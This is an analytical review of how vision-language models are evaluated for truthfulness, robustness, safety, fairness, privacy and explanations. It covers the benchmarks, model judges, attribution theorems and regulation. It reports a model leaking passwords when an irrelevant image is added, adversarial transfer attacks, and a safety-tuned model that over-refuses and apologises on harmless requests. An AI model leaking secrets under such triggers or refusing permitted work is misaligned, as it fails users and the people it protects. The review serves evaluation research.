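This is the reverse of an image-reliance control, because the added picture shouldn't affect the answer. MiniGPT-4-L2 revealed no passwords when given only text, but revealed them about a third of the time when a meaningless picture came with the request. It would have passed a text-only safety test, so a common framework for VLMs can't simply reuse scores from tests of the language model inside them.

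Zhang and colleagues then applied eight published remedies to one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two target hallucination, two replace the image encoder with one trained to resist attacks, and four target safety. The next table shows scores for the five properties, calculated from the ten published parts.

| Remedy | Aim | Truthfulness | Robustness | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
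| None | | 51.2 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 54.5 | 37.5 | 48.5 |
| RLAIF | Hallucination | 44.4 | 54.1 | 59.3 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 55.4 |
| VCD | Hallucination | 46.2 | 52.7 | 43.1 | 48.2 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| FARECLIP | Robustness | 40.4 | 69.5 | 52.1 | 50.6 | 38.7 | 50.2 |
| SimCLIP | Robustness | 41.0 | 70.5 | 46.7 | 52.1 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
| VLGuard | Safety | 43.4 | 55.0 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| SPA-VL | Safety | 44.2 | 51.7 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 66.0 |
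| ECSO | Safety | 45.1 | 52.6 | 60.8 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 50.9 |
| ETA | Safety | 45.1 | 52.8 | 72.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 55.5 |

All eight remedies lowered truthfulness, including the two designed to reduce hallucination. Zhang and colleagues explain that RLAIF raised the model's score for basic perception from 66.9 to 74.6 but made the model easier to mislead. The robust encoders pass less visual detail to the language model, which hurts perception. These results are strong evidence for testing several properties together, because a developer who measured only robustness would have seen FARECLIP's gain of 18 points and missed the loss of 11 in truthfulness. However, they come from one fairly old base model, so the size of the losses may not carry over to others.

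VLGuard's high overall score needs careful interpretation because its 2,000 training examples are mostly refusals, and most tasks under safety, fairness and privacy reward refusing. Those three properties make up six of the ten components of the mean. In a separate experiment, a model trained on VLGuard's data scored 100 on a fairness task about visual preferences, which counts refusing to state a preference as correct, while a model trained on the same number of examples from SPA-VL scored 4. The VLGuard model also often began with an apology when given harmless requests, such as pointing out hazards in a picture. Hirota and colleagues would have treated many of its answers on the fairness task as missing data.

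The team also built its own remedy by rewriting VLGuard's examples as step-by-step reasoning and adding the FARECLIP encoder. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score to 69.7, the highest of any open model in the study. But the team had used the same benchmark to guide the design, so a test on other data would be more convincing.

GPT-4V leads the ranking with 78.3, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 76.7 and GPT-4o with 76.6. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are several generations behind GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which Javadov and colleagues tested in 2026. The extension to MultiTrust-X added nine models to the original list, but the ranking still reflects that earlier period. The benchmark is now useful mainly for its design and its record of the trade-offs between remedies.

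### A shared protocol and its limits

*VHELM* has the best-documented protocol of the four. Every model gets the same prompts, with no worked examples and with standard sampling settings, and the team publishes the prompts, raw answers and scores. Anyone who dislikes a scoring rule can therefore apply another to the same answers, which is what laboratories A and B would have needed.

*VHELM* turns most questions into multiple choice and requires an exact match, but some open models ignored the instruction to give only the letter of an option. The 80-billion-parameter IDEFICS model scored 0.1% on a set of everyday visual questions, while the much smaller IDEFICS2 scored 86.1%. When a model judge rated both models' captions on a scale from 1 to 5, they scored 2.2 and 2.3. The 0.1% score therefore probably reflects trouble following the answer format more than poor visual ability.

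*VHELM* found no significant differences between groups in most of its fairness comparisons. It warns against being reassured by this, because fairness may be subtle and "not truly tested by existing benchmarks". A framework assembled from existing datasets cannot measure what those datasets miss, however carefully it standardises the procedure.

To rank models, *VHELM* uses the mean win rate, the chance that a model beats another one picked at random on a given measure. This avoids putting accuracies and five-point ratings on the same scale. But it ignores margins, so a win by a tenth of a point counts as much as a win by thirty points. It also depends on which other models are included. Five of the 22 models are versions of Gemini 1.5, so a model that beats all five on a dataset gets 5 of the 21 possible wins there, even though beating such similar models is largely one achievement.

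The published run of *VHELM*, which calls itself a living benchmark and invites additions, ended in September 2024. In that run, GPT-4o came first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fourth and GPT-4V tenth. MultiTrust-X ranks the same three in the opposite order, so a buyer using both broad benchmarks would get contradictory advice about which to trust. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, because the model versions may differ, and *VHELM* counts perception, knowledge and reasoning while MultiTrust-X gives more weight to refusals.

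Both benchmarks report single figures without uncertainty ranges in their main results. With 1,000 questions, *VHELM*'s cap for each dataset, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other. Neither benchmark sets an acceptance threshold.

### Refusal, harm and attacks in MMDT and VMDT

MMDT measures safety by how often a harmful request gets past the model's refusals and how often the response is harmful. Gemini 1.5 Pro let 23.3% of requests through and GPT-4o let through 22.2%, but 21.3% of Gemini's responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% of GPT-4o's. Counting refusals alone would have made the two models look almost equally safe. Xu and colleagues also measured group and individual fairness separately and found no observable correlation between them, which fits the earlier evidence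 that fairness is not a single property.

Attacks are harder to standardise. Potter and colleagues optimised their adversarial inputs against a few chosen models and then used them on all the others. Such transfer attacks are convenient because they also work on models whose gradients the tester can't see. But a model may resist them only because it differs from the ones they were made for, so the score is again an upper bound on robust accuracy. MultiTrust-X has the same weakness. CogVLM and InternVL-Chat resisted its attacks unusually well, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks built on other models transferred less easily to these two because they have larger, specialised image encoders.

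The privacy tests in both benchmarks count skill at inferring locations as a fault, because it can be used to trace people. GPT-4o named the right country for 98.2% of MMDT's street views and the right city for 60.2%, which would count as a success on a geography benchmark. VMDT found that larger models that take video as input did worse on privacy, because they inferred locations better, and on fairness, but they hallucinated less and resisted attacks better. Safety did not correlate with size.

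When properties move in opposite directions, a good average can hide a poor result on one of them. The open model InternVL2.5-78B had the highest average, about 73, among the models VMDT tested on reading video. Yet all the open models in that test produced harmful content at significantly higher rates than the closed ones.

### Turning several scores into one

Suppose a framework did include explanations, and two models got the following invented scores out of 100.

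| | Fairness | Robustness | Explanation | Equal weights | Robustness counts double | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 60 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Model B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65 |

Model A ranks higher if the scores are weighted equally, but Model B does if robustness counts double or if each model is judged by its worst score. The scores are the same in every case, so more testing can't settle which model is better. That depends on whether 25 extra points of fairness make up for 15 fewer points of robustness. They may for a tool that sorts holiday photographs, where nobody gains from an attack, but not for one that checks identity cards.

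Equal weighting is also a choice, and how a framework divides its properties can hide that choice. If the designers split robustness into natural changes and attacks and averaged all the parts, robustness would count double even though no one had decided it should.

MultiTrust-X's own results contain a similar reversal. With equal weights, VLGuard beats SPA-VL by 67.4 to 66.0, but if privacy counts double, SPA-VL wins by 67.8 to 67.2. SPA-VL also wins if models are ranked by their worst score among the five properties, which is truthfulness for both (44.2 to 43.4). But if the properties are split into their ten parts, the worst score for both models is resistance to attacks, where VLGuard wins by 34.4 to 29.6. Ranking models by their worst score therefore also requires deciding how finely to divide the properties.

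Averaging also assumes that a point means the same thing on every measure. MultiTrust-X combines accuracies, correlations, toxicity ratings and refusal rates. Putting them on a scale from 0 to 100 gives them the same range, but it doesn't make ten points of refusal worth ten points of accuracy. Defenders of a single score can fairly say that buyers have to choose one model, and will weigh the properties themselves if nobody does it for them. The overall score does little harm as long as the separate scores appear beside it, as they do in MultiTrust-X, and readers can apply their own weights.

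### When a model marks the answers

Human judges are slow and expensive, so these benchmarks use models to help score free-form answers. VHELM uses a VLM called Prometheus-Vision for part of its scoring. MultiTrust-X uses GPT-4, whose ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.91 on a sample. VMDT uses GPT-4o to identify harmful text, and it agreed with people 88% of the time.

Even with 88% agreement, the measured rate of harm can be far off when harm is rare. Suppose the judge is wrong 12% of the time in each direction. A model that produces harmful text in 40% of cases would get a measured rate of 42%, but a model with a true rate of 5% would get 16%, because most of its apparent failures would be false alarms. The first model produces harmful text eight times as often as the second, but its measured rate would be less than three times as high. Such errors make the safest models hardest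 to tell apart, which are the ones a buyer would compare for a sensitive use.

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested the judges directly. They took good answers to questions about images, had Gemini 3.1 Pro insert one error into each, such as the wrong breed of dog or a statue that isn't there, and had people check the results. They kept the changes that turned out to be harmless as a separate group. Four models then acted as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. The table shows how often a change did not affect the judge's verdict, as a range across the four judges and several wordings of the instructions. A perfect judge would score 0% for real errors (first column) and 100% for harmless changes (second column).

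| The judge's task | A real error made no difference | A harmless change made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer alone | 24.6% to 47.6% | 25.8% to 50.0% |
| Pick the better of two answers | 11.6% to 22.8% | 12.0% to 22.5% |
| Score an answer against a reference | 15.1% to 21.8% | 17.3% to 26.1% |

Judges that scored answers one at a time, the most common practice, missed between a quarter and nearly half of the errors. Khan and colleagues recommend comparing answers in pairs, which reduced the share of errors missed to between a ninth and a quarter.

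The second column weakens that recommendation. When the change was harmless, judges comparing pairs still reacted to it at least 77% of the time, almost as often as when it was a real error. Khan and colleagues note this tendency to prefer one answer even when both are equally good. Some of the judges' apparent skill at finding errors may therefore be a preference for the unedited text. The harmless changes began as attempts to insert an error, so a few may be borderline cases where a lower mark was fair. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge of pairs, but it had also written the original answers and inserted the errors, which could have given it an advantage.

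Extra reasoning by the judge didn't reliably help, and in pairwise comparisons it generally made the results worse. Judges also sometimes described an error in their written justification without lowering the score. The protocol of a common framework should therefore include the judge's name and version, its instructions and its error rates.

### What researchers actually test

A framework becomes a standard only if people use it. Two reviews have counted what researchers measure. *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), a review accepted for publication in October 2026, covers papers published between January 2022 and March 2026. Its search of five databases found 34 peer-reviewed studies that tested at least one of eight properties in a medical VLM.

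| Property | Studies | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 14 | 41.2% |
| Hallucination | 9 | 26.5% |
| Performance on data unlike the training data | 6 | 17.6% |
| Visual grounding | 5 | 14.7% |
| Interpretability | 4 | 11.8% |
| Fairness | 4 | 11.8% |
| Calibration and uncertainty | 2 | 5.9% |
| Safety | 2 | 5.9% |

The counts add up to 46, so at least 22 of the 34 studies tested only one property and couldn't detect the trade-offs that MultiTrust-X found. Only five studies (14.7%) used any control for image reliance. At least nine of the 14 robustness studies therefore had no such control and couldn't distinguish a robust model from one that ignored the scans.

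These figures come from a small, selective set of papers. Adding or removing one study would change any of the shares by about three points. The review excluded papers that reported only accuracy, so the share of all medical VLM papers that test fairness is presumably lower than 11.8%. Sadanandan and colleagues tracked another 29 preprints separately, and they didn't register their review plan in advance. But the imbalance between robustness and fairness is too large for these limitations to explain.

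Sadanandan and colleagues propose MiTEC, the Minimum Trustworthiness Evaluation Checklist. Its eight items are meant to help authors, reviewers and regulators check whether a study has tested more than task accuracy. They consider the largest gaps to be controls for grounding, reports of calibration, fairness analysis and safeguards for use in practice. A checklist takes little effort, and journals could adopt it without waiting for agreement on methods. It would make missing tests easy to see. But it can't make the reported results comparable unless it also specifies how to run each test, because researchers could tick "fairness" after comparing error rates in one study and looking for stereotypes in another.

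The situation is worse for explanations. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 studies, published between January 2020 and January 2024, that explained attention-based models with several kinds or streams of input. It describes the evaluation of explanations in this field as "largely non-systematic". Of the 55 studies, 37 relied at least partly on qualitative judgement, such as showing a few heat maps and remarking that they look sensible, and 26 are listed under no other kind of measure (both counts come from the review's list of papers). Only three studies reported evaluations by groups of people, and one of those mainly rated the quality of text summaries rather than explanations.

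The review lists eighteen studies under "faithfulness", but it uses the word broadly. Half of them scored text by how many words it shares with a reference text written by people. A model that had learned to imitate human explanations would do well on these scores however it reached its answer, so they come closer to measuring plausibility. The review describes only two studies that ran deletion tests on image and text separately, and just one that checked whether explanations stay stable when the data change slightly. None randomised the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes, which is a simple way to detect a heat map that doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

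Many of the 55 studies don't combine images and text, and some concern text alone, so the counts don't describe VLM research precisely. The studies also predate most current systems. Still, the review helps explain why the broad benchmarks leave explanations out. Benchmark builders mostly adapt existing tests, and they would have found few tests of explanations that anyone had applied consistently.

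### Official standards and the European timetable

Standards bodies and legislators can require a minimum level of performance, which research benchmarks cannot. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. Its list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI includes fairness, explainability, security and resilience, and is broader than that of any of the four benchmarks. Organisations using the framework choose their own metrics and decide how much risk to accept.

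The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for assessing bias without running a particular bias test on a model. Both documents cover AI in general, so neither specifies what should replace a hidden image patch, how to score a refusal or whether to run a VLM without its image.

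The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a binding requirement. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing. Once the EU formally adopts those standards, the law will presume that a provider that follows them meets the corresponding requirements. The Act classifies systems mainly by use, so a VLM counts as high-risk when someone builds it into a recruitment tool or a medical device.

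The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review in July 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay gives the standards bodies time to write testable standards, but it removes the nearest deadline that might have forced a choice between competing measures. Even a finished robustness standard could let providers choose the test for each kind of model. A hospital that buys a VLM for chest scans in 2027 will probably have to set its own pass marks for fairness and image reliance, or accept the supplier's.

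## Why no standard has settled

Whether that hospital should wait for a standard depends on whether a single standard is possible. The separate tests, broad benchmarks and reviews are good evidence that nobody has agreed on one yet, but much weaker evidence that none could exist, because money, regulation or time might remove the causes of the delay.

### Access to the inside of a model

Gradient and attention methods need access to a model's internals, but companies that sell the use of a model over the internet usually return only its outputs. Outsiders therefore can't run these methods on many of the most widely used models, and a standard that required them would leave those models out.

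*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that recent audits of leading systems relied mainly on black-box access, which lets an auditor only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access to the weights, activations and gradients, an auditor can run stronger attacks on the model, interpret it more thoroughly and train it further. In image classification, three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, so a black-box auditor could run only the fourth.

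*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Black-box tests don't depend on the model's architecture, auditors can easily repeat them, and the results show how the system would behave in practice. The last point assumes that the company gives auditors the same model it gives customers.

Limited access to a model's internals is an obstacle to only part of a standard. Testers need only the model's outputs to measure error rates for each group, refusals, and the effects of blurring or removing the image. A standard could require these tests for every model and add white-box tests where auditors can get access. Casper and colleagues discuss ways to grant such access with little security risk, and they want auditors to state what access they had.

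Open models also lack a standard, which secrecy does not explain. Anyone can download ViLT, but the two studies in the 2023 survey that tested it for bias used different measures.

### Models that change faster than tests

Vatsa and colleagues call a common framework "difficult but essential" because VLM architectures differ. Tests also fall behind new architectures, as the 13-method benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues shows. They trace vision transformers from the original 2020 design, through 2021 designs that restrict attention to small windows, to later hybrid and linear-attention designs. Of the six earlier heat-map benchmarks they list, two include the original kind of transformer and none includes the later kinds.

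This is evidence that tests lag behind models. It is only a conjecture that architectures change faster than anyone can write a standard, since none of these studies timed either process. Tests that use only outputs may age more slowly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) scored 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to see which benchmarks agreed with each other. They report that their findings held when they repeated the analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024.

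Shared software hasn't solved the problem either. The Quantus library offers standard implementations of many explanation metrics, but researchers still report conflicting results. Nishankar and colleagues blame inconsistent settings, such as what fills a hidden patch and how much of the image is hidden.

### Rewards for new benchmarks

Many researchers suspect that creating a new benchmark helps a career more than maintaining an old one. The closest evidence comes from a review of 445 papers from six leading conferences, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). Each paper introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one, and the number of such papers rose every year.

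That growth fits the suspicion but doesn't establish it. Language model research as a whole grew over the same years, and the review excluded papers that only repackaged an earlier benchmark, so it can't be used to compare new work with maintenance. It also has no data on hiring, funding or citations. The conjecture about rewards is still plausible, because upkeep is expensive. The analysis by Desai and colleagues took about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors, and the maintainers of a shared benchmark face new costs whenever new models appear. RobustBench has lasted for years, so maintenance is possible, but *VHELM*'s published run ended in 2024.

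Limited access and a lack of funding for maintenance help explain why no standard exists yet, but they don't show that one is impossible. Regulators could require access, and funders could pay for maintenance.

### Scores that may not measure what their names say

The argument that no standard is possible starts from the constructs to be measured. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. In their example, American healthcare programmes used a model to find the patients who most needed extra care, and the model estimated need by predicting costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. Black and white patients with similar needs had incurred very different costs, partly because their access to care differed. A measure can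 therefore fail even when people broadly agree on what they want to measure.

People also disagree about what fairness means. Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, which depend on context and can conflict. They discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both statements can be true, as the fairness theorem implies. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, and that framing them as mathematics hides the choice between values from the people it affects most.

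Benchmark papers often don't make clear what they measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of all the papers had either a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

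A benchmark may measure the right thing even if its designers never justified it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites this review and concludes that the lack of validation makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading".

Desai and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing how benchmarks rank models. Two benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks of different properties do. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly agreed, but those for different abilities agreed about as much as those for the same ability. Correlations between bias benchmarks were often near or below zero. Rankings for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks, so a model's rank depended more on the benchmark than on the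 type of bias.

Their clearest case is accuracy on BBQ, the source of SB-Bench, *Melange* and DeepBias. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In one kind of question, Maria and John both go to the gym, and the model must answer who is strong. The answer "John" may reflect a stereotype, or it may reflect a failure to recognize that the passage doesn't include this information.

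This result needs some caution because bias benchmarks agree so little that a reasoning benchmark can easily correlate more strongly with BBQ than other bias benchmarks do. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many tests. They warn that bias benchmarks may agree weakly because bias has several parts, rather than because the benchmarks are bad. They tested BBQ in its text form, so versions with images may behave differently.

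The same study found that benchmarks for over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, agree more closely than safety benchmarks do on average. To compare two benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted each model's answers with a single ability score for both benchmarks, and again with a separate score for each. They measured the predictions by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate scores raised AUC by only 0.010 for pairs of over-refusal benchmarks, compared with 0.012 for pairs of ability benchmarks and an average of 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Over-refusal has a fairly narrow meaning, so this result suggests that benchmarks can agree when their designers have the same specific failure in mind.

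### Explanations without an answer key

Explanations are also hard to test because nobody knows which parts of an ordinary photograph produced a model's answer, so there is no correct explanation to compare them with. Tasks designed to have a known explanation, such as grids of coloured shapes, only partly solve this problem.

Trustworthiness tests are harder to validate without an answer key, but it can be done. Social scientists measure many things that have no answer key, such as socioeconomic status. They check whether a measure agrees with others, covers the whole concept and predicts related facts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, draws on this tradition and treats validity as a matter of degree that depends on context.

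Agreement between measures is a weak check, however. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures can give a false sense of security. For example, two risk scores that both count arrests as crimes will agree and share the same error. Even deletion and insertion, two tests of heat maps, can rank methods in nearly opposite orders. A better check is whether a heat map predicts how the model's output changes when someone changes the input.

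### The impossibility theorem for attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the best-known attribution methods can't pass that check in general. Suppose a tester wants to know how the output $f$ changes when one feature, such as the brightness of a patch, moves by up to $\delta$ in either direction. The theorem covers methods with two properties.

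- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

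The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, with some reference values outside the range the tester asks about. The second is that the family of possible models includes models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

Now take any two behaviours the tester wants to tell apart, such as an output that rises with brightness and one that falls. The tester applies a rule that looks only at the attribution scores. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right over all models with one behaviour, and sensitivity its lowest chance over all models with the other. Then

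$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the scores already reaches 1. An invented example shows why the scores don't help. Three models each have a single feature, brightness. The photograph has a brightness of 0.5, and the black reference image has a brightness of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | Score for brightness |
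|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output for the photograph minus the output for black, which is 0.60 for A, B and C. But brightening the photograph slightly raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same is possible with many features, because for any local behaviour and any score there is a model that has both.

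A standard therefore can't use a score of zero from these methods as proof that a model ignores a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, or a positive score as proof that more of the feature would raise the output.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst case over a family of models, so explanation methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten small networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the three image datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better.

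The image results are less relevant to VLMs than they seem. The experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature and changed it by at most 10% of its range, while people reading heat maps look at whole regions. The theorem also applies to groups of features, including regions, but the experiments don't show how often a map of regions would mislead someone in practice.

The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear. Grad-CAM isn't generally complete, because it sets negative totals to zero. Plain gradients also fall outside the theorem. They correctly describe very small changes to an input but can fail for larger ones, so a method outside the theorem isn't necessarily reliable. When the model is linear, most methods are correct, including those the theorem covers.

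The tester can also skip the map and query the model. Suppose the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the tester wants to know whether it ever moves by $\varepsilon$ or more within the range $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen values, a simple test never raises a false alarm, and

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries detect such a feature at least 92% of the time. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000. Nobody could check every pixel of a photograph this way, so the tester has to decide which few changes matter. The test then needs no access to the model's internals, provided the service returns a score and not only an answer.

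Other impossibility results have different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. It also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under strong correlation no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. These results limit what one ranking of features can guarantee, but they don't show that specific questions about a model can't be tested.

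### From "contested" to "cannot be standardised"

The argument that no standard is possible seems to have this form:

- Fairness, robustness and explanation each have several meanings, and some of them conflict.
- A standard can measure a property only if people agree on what the property is.
- So no standard for these properties is possible.

A standard test can exist without agreement on what fairness means. Jacobs and Wallach note that some traditions of measurement require a single agreed understanding, while others ask only that researchers state which understanding they are measuring. For a model that flags chest scans, a standard could specify equal detection rates for men and women, and fix the scans, the prompt and the scoring rule. Someone who thinks fairness means equal precision could accept the result as accurate and still object that the test measures the wrong thing.

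Even height can be defined in more than one way. Hair and shoes may or may not count, and Jacobs and Wallach point out that sitting height may matter more for someone who uses a wheelchair. A rule to measure standing height without shoes makes measurements comparable, but it doesn't settle which height matters for designing a kitchen.

Khanbayov and colleagues did something similar for image reliance in their droplet test. They fixed three perturbations, the correct response to each and the best score possible without using the video, without having to define visual understanding. These details have to be exact, because dropping one of the three ruler conditions, for instance, would raise the best blind score from one in three to one in two. They also corrected two errors in earlier versions of their protocol, an inverted response to the frame rate and a ruler whose marks they had wrongly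 taken to be 1 millimetre apart. Such errors are easier to find when a protocol specifies exact numbers.

In their checklist, Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the concept they measure, say what they leave out, score its parts separately and check whether the answer format affects results. Designers can do all of this and still disagree about fairness.

The objection still has some force, because a careful definition in a standard won't stop a seller from advertising a "fairness score" of 92. Someone also has to choose the criterion, and that choice favours some people's values over others'. The disagreement over these concepts and the problem of weighting the properties are strong reasons to think there can't be a single score that everyone should accept as a measure of trustworthiness. But these arguments don't rule out a single standard in the sense of a shared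 set of procedures with stated purposes.

### Standards for each use

If a procedure needs a stated purpose, a separate standard for each use seems natural. Different uses can require different properties. Mondal and Jagtap argue that scientific applications need models that obey physical conservation laws and estimate their uncertainty reliably, requirements that would mean little for a model that captions holiday photographs. The relative seriousness of different errors also varies between uses. Setting standards by use would let people who know the setting choose the criterion and the acceptance threshold.

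The main objection to a separate standard for each use is that the developer of a general-purpose VLM can't test it for every setting before release. Dozens of standards could also recreate the present confusion, and a supplier might place its product in whichever category has the easiest test.

These are good reasons to keep some parts of testing common to every use. Each report could give the sampling settings, the refusal rate for each group, the share of unreadable answers and the score without the image, since these affect how to interpret almost any result. The test data, the fairness criterion and the threshold would depend on the use. There would be no universal ranking of models, but a buyer with a single purpose has little need for one.

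### Gaming and freezing

A good test can get worse once people depend on it. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that judged teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Schools manipulated the scores, and teachers narrowed their lessons to what the tests covered. VLM developers could similarly game a benchmark's public questions.

Outputs alone may not reveal whether a model ignores an input by accident or because it was trained to. Khanbayov and colleagues point out that both produce the same record. Even without cheating, fixed tests also stop separating the best models from average ones over time. Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks because the best models scored hardly better than the median model.

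A standard can also entrench a poor measure. Something like this may already be happening with BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. If that score partly measures reasoning, a developer could report less "bias" with each release just by building models that reason better. An official standard based on BBQ would make the score harder to replace, because companies would have paid to comply and buyers would want figures they could compare with old ones.

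These are strong arguments against a permanent set of questions, but weaker ones against having any standard. Without a standard, a developer can run several benchmarks and publish only the most flattering results, which is easier than gaming a test that someone else chose. A standard could fix how testers select and score questions, while requiring them to replace the questions regularly and keep unused ones secret. The secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the questions for errors, and scores from different years would be comparable only if some questions stayed the same or testers reran older models on the new ones.

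## What a baseline for security-critical use would measure

Keeping test questions secret and replacing them regularly stops developers from training on them, but it doesn't protect the finished system from people who want it to fail. This matters because some VLMs will guard valuable things. Vatsa and colleagues want dependable models for such security-critical uses, but they don't explain how tests for these uses should differ from others.

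A use is safety-critical if an error can hurt people, as in the self-driving vehicles and assistive healthcare that Chiatti and colleagues mention. It is security-critical if someone gains by making the system err. The amount of fog on a road doesn't depend on how well a car's model handles it, so accuracy on a fair sample of foggy roads is a reasonable guide to later accuracy. But a forger who learns that a system misses one kind of forgery will use that kind every time, even if it was rare in the test. Driving can be both, since someone may tamper with what a car's camera sees.

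### A document check

A bank that opens accounts online might use a VLM to check applicants' identities. Each applicant sends a live photograph of their face, a photograph of an identity document, and a written claim with their name and date of birth. The VLM judges whether the face matches the portrait on the document, whether the printed details match the claim, and whether the document looks genuine. It returns "accept", "reject" or "refer", with a score from 0 to 100 and a sentence giving the reasons. A human reviewer decides the referred cases.

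Dedicated software already does part of this job. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), describes how such software compares a live face with the portrait on an identity card. It turns each photograph into a vector and computes a similarity score, and the system's owner sets the threshold above which the two faces count as the same person. Attackers may want to pass as someone else or to avoid a match with their own earlier record.

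The baseline the bank needs is a minimum level of performance. For each quantity it measures, someone has to set a procedure, a reference result and a pass mark.

### Error under a stated attacker

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the tester states what the attacker can see (the decision, the score or the model's weights), what they can change (the paper document, the image file or the written claim) and how much effort they can spend.

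ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) is an international standard for testing one class of attack, in which someone presents a fake, such as an artificial fingerprint, to a sensor. It requires testers to rate each kind of fake separately and gives an example that shows why. Two systems face ten kinds of fake. System 1 catches every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. System 2 catches 85% of each kind. System 1 has the better average but is worse for security, because anyone who discovers the tenth kind can get in every time. If the operator can keep that kind out by other means, System 1 is better, because it catches all the remaining fakes and System 2 still misses 15% of them.

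System 2 isn't safe either if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The bank should therefore limit attempts and count an attack as successful if any permitted attempt succeeds.

ISO/IEC also warns that these rates depend on the tester's skill. A rate above zero proves only that the attack can work, and another laboratory may get a higher or lower rate. ISO/IEC recommends assuming that the attacker always has the best possible fake, then rating the effort and expertise needed to make one.

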